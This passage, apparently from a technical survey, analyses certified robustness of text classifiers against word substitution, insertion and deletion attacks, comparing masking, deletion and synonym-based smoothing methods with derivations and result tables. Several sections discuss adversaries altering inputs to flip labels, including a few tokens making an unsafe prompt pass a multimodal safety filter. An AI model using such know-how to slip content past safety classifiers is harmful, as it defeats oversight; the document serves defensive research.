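At first, showing the classifier more pixels improves its accuracy enough to enlarge the certificates. Beyond 45 pixels, accuracy barely improves, while Δ keeps growing. Eight changed pixels can shift a vote share by 0.38 if 45 pixels are visible and by 0.67 if 100 are, and a shift of 0.67 can overturn any majority. Levine and Feizi attacked the 45-pixel classifier with an existing program, which had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the true median radius lies between 8 and 31.

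For text, the result depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues tested RoBERTa on AGNEWS, whose labels are four news topics, and on SST2, which contains short sentences from film reviews.

| Words hidden | Accuracy on AGNEWS | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |

A news story usually contains many clues to its topic, so a few random words often reveal it, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word. Zeng and colleagues describe a text in which "love" is the only word that isn't neutral. If the masking rate is above 50%, most variants hide "love" and the vote can't recover the sentiment. Sentences in SST2 are also short, and a 17-word sentence keeps only one or two words at a masking rate of 90%.

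### Random words in place of masks

A defender could replace words with random ones instead of hiding them. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) analysed this kind of noise. The method keeps each item of the input with probability a and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen uniformly at random. The paper tested it on images and molecules, but notes that the theory also applies to fixed-length token sequences under the Hamming distance.

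Suppose the attacker changes "movie" to "film", and let b be the probability that the noise replaces a word with one particular other word. Variants with "movie" in that position have total probability a under the original text and b under the altered one, and these probabilities are swapped for variants with "film" there. All other variants are equally likely under both texts. The worst base classifier would give the top label to all the "movie" variants and none of the "film" variants, so that label's vote share would fall by a − b. With a = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the drop is just under 0.1, almost exactly the Δ for hiding 90% of the words.

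When several words change, Lee and colleagues sort the variants by how much more likely they are under the original text than under the altered one. They assign the top label to variants in that order until the variants' probabilities under the original text add up to the label's vote share. They then add up the same variants' probabilities under the altered text. Because the noise treats all values alike, this total depends only on how many positions differ and, as with masking, not on which replacements are chosen.

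Masking and random replacement give about equally strong certificates for a single changed word at the same vote share, but that share is harder to reach with random replacement. Masking might leave only "I" and "like" visible in "I really like the movie". Random replacement might turn the same sentence into "I gravel like seventeen until", and the classifier can't tell which words are original.

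Levine and Feizi estimated how much information about the original image remains after masking and after random replacement, for images the size of those in ImageNet. They set both kinds of noise so that a vote share of 0.596 would certify one change, and assumed for simplicity that all images are equally likely. Under these conditions, a masked image carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a randomly altered image about 51,000. In their comparison, the median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels for masking and 4 for random replacement. On ImageNet, it was 16 pixels for masking and a single colour channel of one pixel for random replacement.

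Lee and colleagues also tested how conservative their certificates are by trying every possible one-pixel and two-pixel attack on black-and-white MNIST digits. The classifier's true robust accuracy was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, while the certified figures were 92.1% and 77.4%. Their proof must cover the worst base classifier with the observed vote share, an assumption that becomes more pessimistic as the number of changes grows.

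### Proofs without random votes

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved some texts safe against any single replacement without using random variants. Their certificates apply to an ordinary network and have no sampling error.

They measure how far the vectors of chosen words can move before the label changes. Finding this distance exactly takes too much computation for realistic networks, so they calculate a lower bound. As in interval bound propagation, they follow a region of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, but they bound each layer's output with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers. They then compare the result with the diameter of the vector space, the greatest distance between any two points in it. If the safe distance for one word exceeds the diameter, every other word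 in the vocabulary lies within that distance, so the attacker can't change the label by replacing that word.

A proof against every replacement needs a safe distance larger than the diameter. La Malfa and colleagues found some IMDB texts that met this condition, using a small convolutional network with short word vectors learned for the task. Most texts fell well short. On SST, the average safe distance for one word was 0.278 of the diameter with vectors of 5 numbers, 0.141 with 10 and 0.002 with 100.

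Loose bounds are only part of the reason some word positions can't be certified against every replacement. La Malfa and colleagues searched for plausible replacements that would change the label. Using 50-dimensional word vectors from the standard GloVe collection, they found one for about 81% of the words in SST sentences and 40% of those in IMDB reviews. No method could certify those positions, because the networks fail there. They suggest that longer texts are more robust because the evidence for the label is spread over more words. Their experiments didn't include attention-based networks such as BERT.

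### Helping the classifier with damaged text

Since Δ doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, a defender can add any processing step after the masking without weakening the proof. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use a large language model to repair the noisy text and then classify the repaired version. If the noise is uniform random masking, the repair step is part of the base classifier f. The certificate then covers the same any-word attack set as RanMASK, with the same Δ, and the repair can increase the radius only by raising the vote share.

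RSMI, the method of Moon and colleagues, also combines noise and masking, but its theorem covers a different set of attacks. RSMI adds Gaussian noise to the network's hidden layers. The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same as long as the word vectors move no more than a certain straight-line distance. It doesn't guarantee the label for any particular number of changed words, because one replacement can move the vectors further than several close synonyms would.

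The masking in RSMI can't provide the missing guarantee. RSMI hides the words that most affect the classifier's loss, assuming that an attacker has probably tampered with them. An attack can therefore change which words are hidden, but the derivation of Δ requires the positions to be chosen independently of the words. The same problem affects a variant of RanMASK that is more likely to hide words to which a language model assigns low probability. Zeng and colleagues used that variant in attack experiments and kept uniform masking for their certificates.

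RSMI nevertheless did well against the three attack programs. On IMDB with BERT, its average accuracy under attack was 65.1%, compared with 50.1% without the masking step, 31.0% for SAFER and 11.3% for an undefended classifier. These results apply only to those attacks, and Moon and colleagues report no certified accuracy for a given number of changed words.

### Attacks on text and an image together

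*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends any-word certificates to classifiers that take both text and an image as input. The attacker may change up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) and alter the image by up to a straight-line distance ε. The theorem covers both changes at once, because an attack could stay within the limits of two separate certificates and still change the joint decision.

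Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, on memes whose text and image were each harmless alone but unsafe together. They wanted to prove that the filter would still flag these memes after an attack. In the main experiment, the attacker could only add tokens to the end of the text. Masking works poorly here because a variant is sure to be unaffected only if it hides every added token. If masking hides each of three added tokens with probability 0.25, it hides all three in only 1.6% of the variants. They therefore used random replacement, which can produce the same text with or without the attack.

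The joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens across 100 examples that at least one method could certify, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate that ignored changes to the image. When the attacker could instead replace tokens anywhere, the averages fell to 0.33 for the joint certificate and 1.02 for the text-only certificate. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

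Even these small radii depend on an unusual decision rule. The filter flags an input if the estimated share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 0.000046, whereas RanMASK requires the winning label to keep more than half the votes. The low threshold makes it much easier to prove that a flagged input stays flagged, but it also makes false alarms more likely, since a single "unsafe" vote among 10,000 variants would flag a harmless input.

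## The case for limiting word-vector distance or counting edits

Some researchers argue that the defender's noise or the limit on the attacker should reflect how similar each replacement is to the original word. A synonym list treats "excellent" and "admirable" as equally good replacements for "good", and a limit on the number of changed words counts replacing "movie" with "film" the same as replacing it with "gravel". Others accept that the attacker may use any word, but reject the assumption that the altered text has as many words as the original.

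### Graded noise in WordDP

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, a defense that uses graded noise but assumes an ordinary synonym-list attack with at most L swaps. WordDP borrows from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individual records in a database. A randomized computation meets the standard if changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. WordDP treats a text as the database and its words as the records, so the classifier is robust if swapping a few words hardly changes the output.

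A random procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two texts X and X′ within the allowed swaps and any set O of outputs,

P( A(X) is in O ) ≤ e^ε × P( A(X′) is in O )

WordDP averages the scores that a base classifier gives to random variants of a text. Under this condition, an attack can at most divide the top label's average score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by e^ε. If s_A and s_B are the two average scores on the original text, the prediction is therefore safe when

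s_A > e^(2ε) × s_B

With two labels, the top score must exceed 0.731 if ε is 0.5 and 0.881 if ε is 1.

The variants come from the texts within L synonym swaps of the input. WordDP gives each variant Z a utility u(Z) = exp(−t), where t is the total change in the classifier's scores between X and Z. It then picks Z with a probability proportional to

exp( ε × u(Z) / (2 − 2/e) )

The noise therefore makes swaps that barely affect the classifier more likely, whether or not the words are close in meaning. The effect is mild. Wang and colleagues take u to be between 1/e and 1, so the most likely variant is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the least likely one. For a text with two possible labels and a top score of 0.95, a certificate requires ε to be below 1.47, so the ratio stays below 2.1.

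Computing these probabilities exactly would require running the classifier on every text within L swaps. WordDP instead samples those texts uniformly and gives more weight to the scores of texts with higher utility. This takes n + 1 runs for n samples, and Wang and colleagues report that it is more than 30 times as efficient as the leading earlier certified method.

Their proof has a gap when L is smaller than the number of words with synonyms. Suppose L = 1 and the attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like the movie". "I truly love the movie" is then a possible variant of the altered text, which is one swap away, but not of the original, which is two swaps away. No finite ε allows this. The proof bounds how much the utility can change but doesn't address this mismatch. The problem disappears if L covers the whole text, because they assume that all the words in a synonym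 set have that same set as their synonyms.

### Synonym ranks in Text-CRS

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, also use a graded limit on the attacker. They argue that SAFER's uniform noise leads to low certified accuracy and is unrealistic, since "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is.

Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by cosine similarity and makes lower-ranked ones less likely, using a staircase distribution. In a list of s words, each word is e^(−5/s) times as likely as the one ranked above it. With s = 100, the probability falls by about 5% per rank, and the last synonym is less than 1% as likely as the original word.

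The certified radius is a total number of ranks. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs 1, replacing it with its fourth-closest costs 4, and the costs add up over the text. Writing κ for 5/s and ln for the natural logarithm, the radius is the larger of

ln(p_A / p_B) / (2κ)  and  −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / κ

With s = 100 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, these come to 29 and 46, so the radius is 46. An attacker could replace 46 words with their closest synonyms, 11 words with their fourth-closest, or one word with its 46th-closest. Neither a plain list nor a plain count can express this tradeoff between the number of changes and their size.

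The proof assumes that a word's synonyms lie along a line and that an attack shifts the centre of the noise along it. But each word has its own ranking of synonyms. The ranking for "excellent" may place "good" seventh and include words that aren't on the list for "good". The radius is justified only if the rankings of a word and its replacement fit on the same line. SAFER avoids this assumption because it measures the overlap between the two words' perturbation sets directly.

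### Reordering, insertion and deletion in Text-CRS

Text-CRS represents a text as an array of n word vectors, with padding vectors at the end if the text is short. Every edit then moves vectors, changes them, or does both. Each kind of edit has its own noise and unit of measurement.

| Edit | Noise | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Staircase distribution over synonyms | Total ranks |
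| Reordering | Shuffling words within random groups | Total places moved by all the words |
| Insertion | Shuffling the whole text and adding Gaussian noise to the vectors | Total places moved, and the straight-line distance between the new vectors and those they displace |
| Deletion | Shuffling the whole text and blanking each vector with a fixed probability | Total places moved, and number of words deleted |

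For reordering with groups of λ words, the radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where distance is the total number of places the words move. Swapping two neighbouring words is a distance of 2. Moving the first word of a five-word text to the end is a distance of 8, since that word moves four places and the other four move one place each.

A reordering certificate can cover texts with different meanings. "Good, not bad" becomes "bad, not good" at a cost of 4.

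For insertion, the second radius comes from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues for images:

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 1.64.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated such distances by measuring how far words lie from their nearest neighbours. For BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words, and about 11% of those drawn from the fifty closest. An insertion certificate therefore doesn't cover every word an attacker might add. Words that are close together can also differ in meaning, as "good" and "bad" do.

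The deletion radius counts words, but even a small radius is hard to certify. For a 50-word input, certifying one deletion requires the top label's vote share to be at least 50 times the runner-up's. Certifying two deletions requires it to be at least 1,225 times the runner-up's, because there are 1,225 ways to choose two words out of 50.

Zhang and colleagues tested 500 texts from each dataset. The table gives BERT's best certified accuracy on IMDB across three noise levels. An undefended classifier is 91.5% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews.

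| Edit | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Reordering | – | – | 92.4% |
| Insertion | – | – | 90.8% |
| Deletion | – | – | 91.4% |

Text-CRS doesn't give a minimum radius for its figures. Its procedure issues a certificate whenever the top label has more than half the vote, even if the radius is tiny. The 92.4% is good evidence that BERT can judge a review with its words shuffled, but it doesn't show how much reordering the certificates cover.

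### What one added word does to a certificate

An attacker who changes "I really like the movie" to "I really do like the movie" inserts a word without replacing any. A RanMASK certificate for the original doesn't cover the altered text, which has six words instead of five. The two texts also can't produce the same masked copy. RanMASK puts a mask in place of each word it hides, so copies of the original always have five items and copies of the altered text always have six.

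Published attack programs such as BAE-I and Clare insert words, so *CERT-ED* argues for certificates based on edit distance. It adapts a two-label method from malware detection to text with any number of labels.

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability p, closes the gaps, and takes a vote over the shortened texts. Both sentences above can produce "I like movie". Deleting "do" is enough to turn the longer sentence into a variant of the shorter one.

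Edit distance also stays small for some minor changes that Hamming distance exaggerates. "I like the movie really" differs from "I really like the movie" at four positions, but one removal and one addition turn one into the other. Splitting "football" into "foot ball" counts as one substitution and one addition. The defender can also split texts into characters instead of words, and the radius then counts character edits.

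For substitutions, the proof works like RanMASK's. The noise deletes all r replaced words with probability p^r, which gives

Δ = 1 − p^r

Let μ be a lower bound on the top label's share and μ′ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The prediction is safe when μ − μ′ > 2Δ, the same rule as in SAFER. Solving for r gives the published certified radius:

r = ⌊ log_p( (2 + μ′ − μ) / 2 ) ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and μ′ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.67 and the radius is 5. The formula doesn't include the text's length, because each word has the same chance of deletion however many others there are.

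### Why the formula also covers additions and removals

Write g for the margin μ − μ′. If the attacker adds r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability p^r, which leaves exactly the variants of the original text. The original margin survives with weight p^r. In the worst case, all the other variants vote for the runner-up. The prediction is safe if

p^r × g − (1 − p^r) > 0, or p^r > 1 / (1 + g)

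If the attacker removes r words, every variant of the altered text is also a possible variant of the original, so the attacker can only discard votes that depended on the removed words. Those votes make up at most 1 − p^r of the total, and the prediction is therefore safe if p^r > 1 − g.

The table applies these conditions with p = 0.9 and g = 0.9.

| What the attacker may do | Condition | Certified radius |
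|---|---|---|
| Remove words | p^r > 1 − g | 21 |
| Add words | p^r > 1 / (1 + g) | 6 |
| Add and remove words | p^r > 1 / (1 + g) | 6 |
| Replace words | p^r > 1 − g/2 | 5 |
| Replace, add and remove words | p^r > 1 − g/2 | 5 |

The published table reverses the labels for adding and removing because the certificate applies to a text that the attacker has already altered.

A replacement is the most damaging edit because it takes away variants that contained the old word and also brings in variants that contain the new one. For an attack with s substitutions, a additions and b removals, the proof guarantees a margin in proportion to

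2p^(s+a) − 1 − (1 − g) × p^(a−b)

*CERT-ED* observes in its appendix that this expression falls as s grows and concludes that the minimum is at r substitutions. That isn't quite right, because with p = 0.5, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the expression is −1.25 for three substitutions but −3 for three removals.

The radius is still correct, because only the sign matters. If r substitutions leave a positive margin, then 1 − g is less than 2p^r − 1. For any mix of edits with s + a + b = r, substituting this into the expression shows that it must exceed

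2p^(s+a) × (1 − p^a) − (1 − p^(a−b))

If the attacker removes at least as many words as they add, the second bracket is zero or negative, so the whole expression is at least zero. If they add more than they remove, the second bracket is no larger than the first, and the factor 2p^(s+a) is greater than 1, so the whole expression is again at least zero. Therefore, if r substitutions are safe, any mix of r edits is also safe.

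As a result, covering additions and removals as well as substitutions does not weaken the guarantee the formula gives for a given vote share. Any loss would come from a lower vote share. A mask shows the classifier where a word is missing, but deletion does not. CERT-ED suggests that this helps RanMASK on short texts, but that long rows of masks may make it harder for the classifier to label long ones correctly.

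They illustrate the certificate with a spam email that has a certified radius of 3. Clare fooled an undefended classifier with a version of the email at an edit distance of 2, so the certificate covers that attack. They acknowledge that an attacker may make more edits than the radius allows, and that in sentiment analysis a few edits may change the correct label.

### Whether Text-CRS certifies any edits

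Text-CRS has certificates for insertion and deletion, but CERT-ED leaves it out of its experiments, arguing that Text-CRS's edit-distance radius is 0 for any text of more than two words.

Their argument starts with an n-word text that fills the whole array. If the attacker deletes the first word, the other n − 1 words each move forward one place and the blank moves n − 1 places to the end, for a total movement of 2(n − 1). Deleting the first r words gives a total of 2r(n − r), as long as r is at most half of n.

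For an n-word text, Text-CRS allows words to move a total of at most n places, and it reaches that limit only if the vote is unanimous. Deleting the first word moves words a total of 2(n − 1) places, which is more than n whenever n is above 2. In a five-word text, for example, the total is 8 and the limit is 5. An edit-distance certificate with a radius of 1 must cover the deletion of any single word, including the first, so Text-CRS can't provide one for texts longer than two words.

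The certificates still cover some deletions. Deleting the last word moves nothing, and in a 100-word text with a unanimous vote, the movement limit allows the deletion of any one word in the second half. If the same text is padded to fill an array of 256, even deleting its first word causes only 198 places of movement, which is within the limit. The claim about two words holds only for texts that fill the array without padding.

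Text-CRS's own proofs support a stronger answer. Its deletion noise shuffles the whole array uniformly, and Zhang and colleagues note in an appendix that such a shuffle gives the same distribution of variants whatever order the words were in before. Reordering therefore can't affect the vote, and the movement limit of n comes from a loose formula. Without that limit, only the number of deleted words matters.

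CERT-ED's argument for removals would then also apply to Text-CRS. With a blanking probability of 0.7 and a margin of 0.9, Text-CRS would certify six deletions anywhere in the text. The objection is correct about the published radii for deletion, but the same noise could support a much better certificate.

That answer doesn't work for insertion, which faces a second objection. An inserted word's vector may be as far from the one it displaces as the two most distant words in the vocabulary are from each other. The insertion radii that Zhang and colleagues report are shorter than that distance, so they can't cover the insertion of an arbitrary word even if moving words isn't counted. In their later work on AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues made the objection more cautiously, writing that certificates of this kind typically fail to cover edits.

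### Deletion rates that depend on length

The best deletion rate for CERT-ED depends on text length. AGNEWS stories average 38 words, and the emails in a spam dataset average 228. The table compares the two datasets using the published results and shows the largest radius the formula could give with 4,000 votes.

| Words deleted | Largest possible radius | Accuracy, AGNEWS | Median radius, AGNEWS | Accuracy, spam | Median radius, spam |
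|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.76% | 0 | 98.19% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33% | 2 | 97.81% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72% | 3 | 97.81% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75% | 3 | 97.81% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.05% | 0 | 84.19% | 25 |

At a rate of 99%, about two thirds of the variants of a 38-word story are empty, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. A 228-word email still keeps two or three words on average, which are often sufficient to identify spam. If a collection mixes short and long texts, a single rate will be too high for some texts or too low for others.

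AdaptDel sets the deletion rate according to the length of the text. A second version, AdaptDel+, also sorts inputs into groups and uses data to tune the rate for each group.

The fixed-rate formula no longer applies, because an attacker who adds or removes a word also changes the deletion rate. Let a text of length ℓ have rate ψ and its altered version, of length ℓ′, have rate ψ′. Keeping a particular set of k words from the original has probability (1 − ψ)^k × ψ^(ℓ−k). If the altered text can produce the same variant, keeping the matching words has probability (1 − ψ′)^k × ψ′^(ℓ′−k). The ratio of these probabilities depends only on the difference in length when the rate is fixed, but it also depends on k when the rate varies.

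Suppose a 100-word text has a deletion rate of 0.9, and adding a word raises the rate to 0.901. If the rate stayed fixed at 0.9, every variant that leaves out the added word would become 0.9 times as likely. With the variable rate, such a variant becomes 0.95 times as likely if it has 5 words, and 0.85 times as likely if it has 15.

AdaptDel handles this by finding the worst possible base classifier. Its proof first identifies the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both texts can produce any variant made from that sequence. The worst classifier gives the top label to the shared variants whose probability falls most, until these make up the share of the vote that the top label must have among all shared variants. In the example, it would start with the longest variants. Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, filling a required weight with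 the least valuable items. The solution gives a lower bound on the top label's share after the attack.

When the rate depends only on length, this bound depends only on the lengths of the original and altered texts, the length of their shared sequence and the original vote share. The defender can therefore compute the bound for each combination of the numbers of additions, removals and substitutions, instead of for every altered text, which would be impractical. For a total of ten edits, there are 66 combinations.

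Huang and colleagues tested the two versions on four language tasks and report stronger certificates on all of them, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. In the best case, the median number of texts covered by a certificate was 30 orders of magnitude higher than with the best earlier certificates. For texts about as long as the spam emails in the CERT-ED results, that gain would add only four or five edits to the radius. Raising the radius from 6 to 10 for those emails increased the number of covered texts by about 28 orders of magnitude, or 7 per edit.

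## What each assumption buys in certified radius

SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED add different kinds of noise, but one formula gives the certified radius for all three. The radius depends on the overlap at each changed word, meaning the share of the noise there that stays the same after the attacker's change. Synonym lists allow larger radii because they let the defender make this overlap much higher.

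### One formula for several kinds of noise

Suppose the noise acts on each position independently. Write π_x(z) for the probability that it turns the word x into the item z, which may be another word, a mask or nothing at all. If the attacker replaces x with x′, the overlap is

q = the sum over z of min( π_x(z), π_x′(z) )

One can draw variants of the original and altered texts in pairs that always match at unchanged positions and match at a changed position with probability q. As in SAFER's proof, the overlaps multiply, so with d changed words no label's vote share can move by more than

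Δ = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_d

| Noise | What happens to each word | Overlap when the word changes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Becomes a random word from its perturbation set | Share of words common to the two perturbation sets |
| Masking | Disappears behind a mask with probability ρ | ρ |
| CERT-ED, replacements only | Disappears completely with probability p | p |
| Random replacement | Stays with probability a, or becomes any particular other word with probability b | 1 − a + b |

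WordDP and CISS don't fit the formula. WordDP chooses all its replacements jointly, and CISS adds noise to a vector for the whole text.

RanMASK hides a fixed number of words, so its masked positions aren't quite independent. If it hides a fraction ρ of the words, the probability that it hides all d changed words is slightly below ρ^d. In a 20-word text with 18 words hidden, it hides six particular words with probability 0.479, compared with 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for independent masking. The difference shrinks as texts get longer.

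### The same vote under different overlaps

Let g again be the gap between the top two vote shares. SAFER's rule that g must exceed 2Δ then becomes

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_d > 1 − g/2

If the top label has 95% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the gap is 0.9 and the product must exceed 0.55. The table shows how many words the attacker can then change if every changed word has the same overlap. The last column assumes a unanimous vote, for which the product must exceed 0.5.

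| Overlap | Changes allowed with a gap of 0.9 | Changes allowed with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number | any number |
| 0.99 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

SAFER could give an overlap of 0.99 with perturbation sets of 100 words that have 99 in common, and masking 90% of the words could give an overlap of 0.9. With the same vote, SAFER's synonym certificate allows 59 word changes and the masking certificate allows 5.

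When the overlap q is near 1 and the vote gap is 0.9, the radius is about 0.6/(1 − q) word changes, so cutting the unshared part of the noise, 1 − q, to a tenth makes the radius about ten times as large. The vote has less influence once it is lopsided. At an overlap of 0.9, going from a gap of 0.9 to a unanimous vote adds only one word to the radius.

### Growing the synonym list to the whole vocabulary

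If SAFER's synonym lists grow until every word is a listed synonym of every other, the attacker can replace "movie" with "gravel". With K = 100, each word's perturbation set still contains only the 100 words closest to it, and the sets for "movie" and "gravel" probably don't share any words. If they don't, the overlap is 0, Δ is 1, and SAFER can't certify robustness to a single replacement, even when the vote is unanimous.

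Most replacements would have this effect. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words and each word belongs to 100 perturbation sets. The 100 words in the set for "movie" belong to at most 10,000 sets in total, so at least 40,000 possible replacements have sets that share no word with the set for "movie".

The defender could raise K to guarantee more overlap. Any two sets of K words from a vocabulary of V words share at least 2K − V words, so their overlap is at least 2 − V/K. Guaranteeing an overlap of 0.9 would require K to be about 91% of the vocabulary, or 45,455 words out of 50,000. SAFER would then keep the original word in only about one variant in 45,000.

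If K equals V, the overlap is 1 and the attacker can change every word. But all texts of the same length then produce the same random variants, so the classifier must give them all the same label.

Masking at 90% also has an overlap of 0.9, but it keeps the original word in one variant out of ten. This is possible because the noise shared by all words is a single uninformative symbol, and the remaining probability goes to the original word.

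The "out-of-vocabulary" token that Ye and colleagues suggest adding to every synonym list is a step towards masking. If the token were one of 100 equally likely items in every perturbation set, it would give unrelated words an overlap of only 0.01. If the noise instead picked the token 90% of the time and otherwise kept the original word, it would be the same as masking each word with 90% probability.

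Noise with a high overlap destroys information. Suppose a classifier receives one noisy item and must predict whether the original word was "good" or "bad", with both equally likely. The highest possible accuracy is 1 − q/2, where q is the overlap. An overlap of 0.9 limits accuracy to 55% for any kind of noise.

An any-word certificate needs a high overlap for every pair of words, including "good" and "bad", while a synonym-list certificate needs it only for pairs on the list. With a synonym list, the noise can make "movie" and "film" indistinguishable but leave "good" and "bad" easy to tell apart, which is why the list can give such a large radius without making the text unreadable.

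### The ceiling for masking

The last column of the table above gives the largest radius that any certificate based on masking can reach. Even with a perfect vote, ρ^d must exceed one half, so the limit is 0 words when the defender hides 50% of the text, 3 at 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. At 50%, one changed word is visible in half of the variants, which is enough to produce a tie. The limits are the same for deletion in CERT-ED.

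A better classifier, more variants, or a language model that restores the hidden words can bring the vote closer to unanimity, but none of them can raise the ceiling. The correction factor β in RanMASK doesn't raise it either. Zeng and colleagues set β to the observed vote share in their experiments, so it equals 1 when the vote is unanimous.

The ceiling applies to proofs that use only the vote shares. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a knapsack argument like the one behind AdaptDel to show what this restriction implies.

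With masking, the altered text can't produce any variant that shows an original word at a changed position. The worst-case classifier gives the top label to those variants first, which leaves that label with a share of p_A − (1 − ρ^d) after the attack. This is the familiar bound, and no proof that uses only p_A can improve on it. Chen and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for classifiers that assign each variant's whole vote to one label, but it doesn't help when every variant of the original text already gets the top label.

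A proof that uses more information about the classifier could exceed the ceiling. AdaptDel, by Huang and colleagues, describes a method by Rocamora and colleagues that limits how sharply a convolutional network's output can change. The method needs no random votes, but it works only for convolutional networks, and AdaptDel reports that the method's accuracy and guarantees are much weaker than those from smoothing.

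The ceiling also applies only when the winning label needs more than half the votes. Chen and colleagues allow any threshold τ, including low ones like the one in the meme filter Delattre and colleagues tested. Suppose a safety filter flags a request when at least 10% of its variants look unsafe. With 90% masking, a harmful request whose variants all look unsafe stays flagged after 21 replacements, because 0.9²¹ is above 0.1.

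One changed word is visible in 10% of the variants, which is enough to get a harmless request flagged even if all its variants looked safe before. The filter therefore has a certified radius of 21 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones.

Another way past the ceiling is for one certificate to treat synonyms differently from other words. The noise could hide each word with probability 0.9 and otherwise replace it with a random word from its synonym chain. Replacing "movie" with "film" would then leave the noise unchanged, for an overlap of 1, while replacing it with "gravel" would give an overlap of 0.9. With a gap of 0.9, the certificate would cover any number of synonym swaps plus five arbitrary replacements. The classifier would see only a tenth of the words, each possibly swapped for a synonym, so the vote would probably be less decisive than with masking alone.

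### RanMASK on five datasets

*CERT-ED* reports a rerun of RanMASK that shows how close real classifiers come to the ceiling. The rerun used RoBERTa as the base classifier, with 1,000 variants to choose the label and another 4,000 to certify it. The datasets include Spam-assassin (emails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). Each cell gives the median certified radius, then the accuracy on unaltered text.

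| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without masking | 80% hidden | 90% hidden | 95% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.02% | 3 (97.86%) | 6 (97.65%) | 11 (96.05%) |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16% | 3 (98.67%) | 6 (97.91%) | 10 (95.62%) |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22% | 2 (93.10%) | 4 (92.09%) | 7 (90.10%) |
| AGNEWS | 38 | 94.84% | 2 (93.91%) | 4 (92.43%) | 4 (88.86%) |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47% | 1 (90.23%) | 2 (86.87%) | 2 (50.00%) |
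| Ceiling | | | 3 | 6 | 13 |

On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median certified radius reaches its ceiling when 80% or 90% of the words are hidden, so only hiding more words can increase it. Moving to 95% adds four or five words to the radius and lowers accuracy by about two points. At 95%, the medians of 11 and 10 are slightly below the ceiling of 13, so the vote also limits the radius.

The limits are tighter for AGNEWS because its stories are short. RanMASK hides a fixed number of words, which lowers the ceilings to 2, 5 and 10 for a 38-word story. The median of 2 at 80% is therefore the most masking could certify for a story of average length. At 95%, RanMASK leaves only two words visible, and the median stays at 4, far below the ceiling of 10. Zeng and colleagues reported AGNEWS medians of 3, 5 and 5, one word higher at each rate.

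On IMDB, the certified radius is limited mainly by the top label's share of the vote. CERT-ED's deletion method also has a median radius of 2 there at a deletion rate of 90%, which means that the top label's share for the median review is only between 69% and 77%. The classifier misjudges many random selections of words from a film review, even though the majority vote is right for most reviews. On Spam-assassin, the same method has a median radius of 6, which requires a share of almost 97%.

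Longer reviews don't get a larger certified radius. *CERT-ED* divides the reviews into four groups by length and reports how many texts the median certificate covers in each. With 90% masking, the counts imply a radius of 2 for both the shortest group, which averages 92 words, and the longest, which averages 461. Accuracy falls from 89.56% in the shortest group to 81.93% in the longest.

On IMDB at 95%, accuracy is exactly 50.00%. Half of the test reviews are positive and half are negative, so this score suggests that the classifier gives every review the same label. If it does, the median radius of 2 is meaningless. *CERT-ED* gives the median certificate's size as about 10^9.4 texts, although two arbitrary changes to a review of average length allow about 10^14.

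Both figures would make sense if half the reviews counted as 0 and the smallest certificate among the others covered every version of a four-word review, with a radius of 4 and about 10^18.8 texts. With an even number of test reviews, the median is the average of the two middle values, which would be 2 for the radius and 9.4 for the logarithm of the number of texts.

CERT-ED deletes 95% of the words in IMDB reviews and still classifies 85.58% of the reviews correctly. A masked copy with the same surviving words contains at least as much information, because it also shows their positions. The masked classifier's drop to 50% accuracy with 95% of the words hidden therefore points to a problem in its training, not to a lack of evidence in the remaining words.

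### How much evidence a text contains

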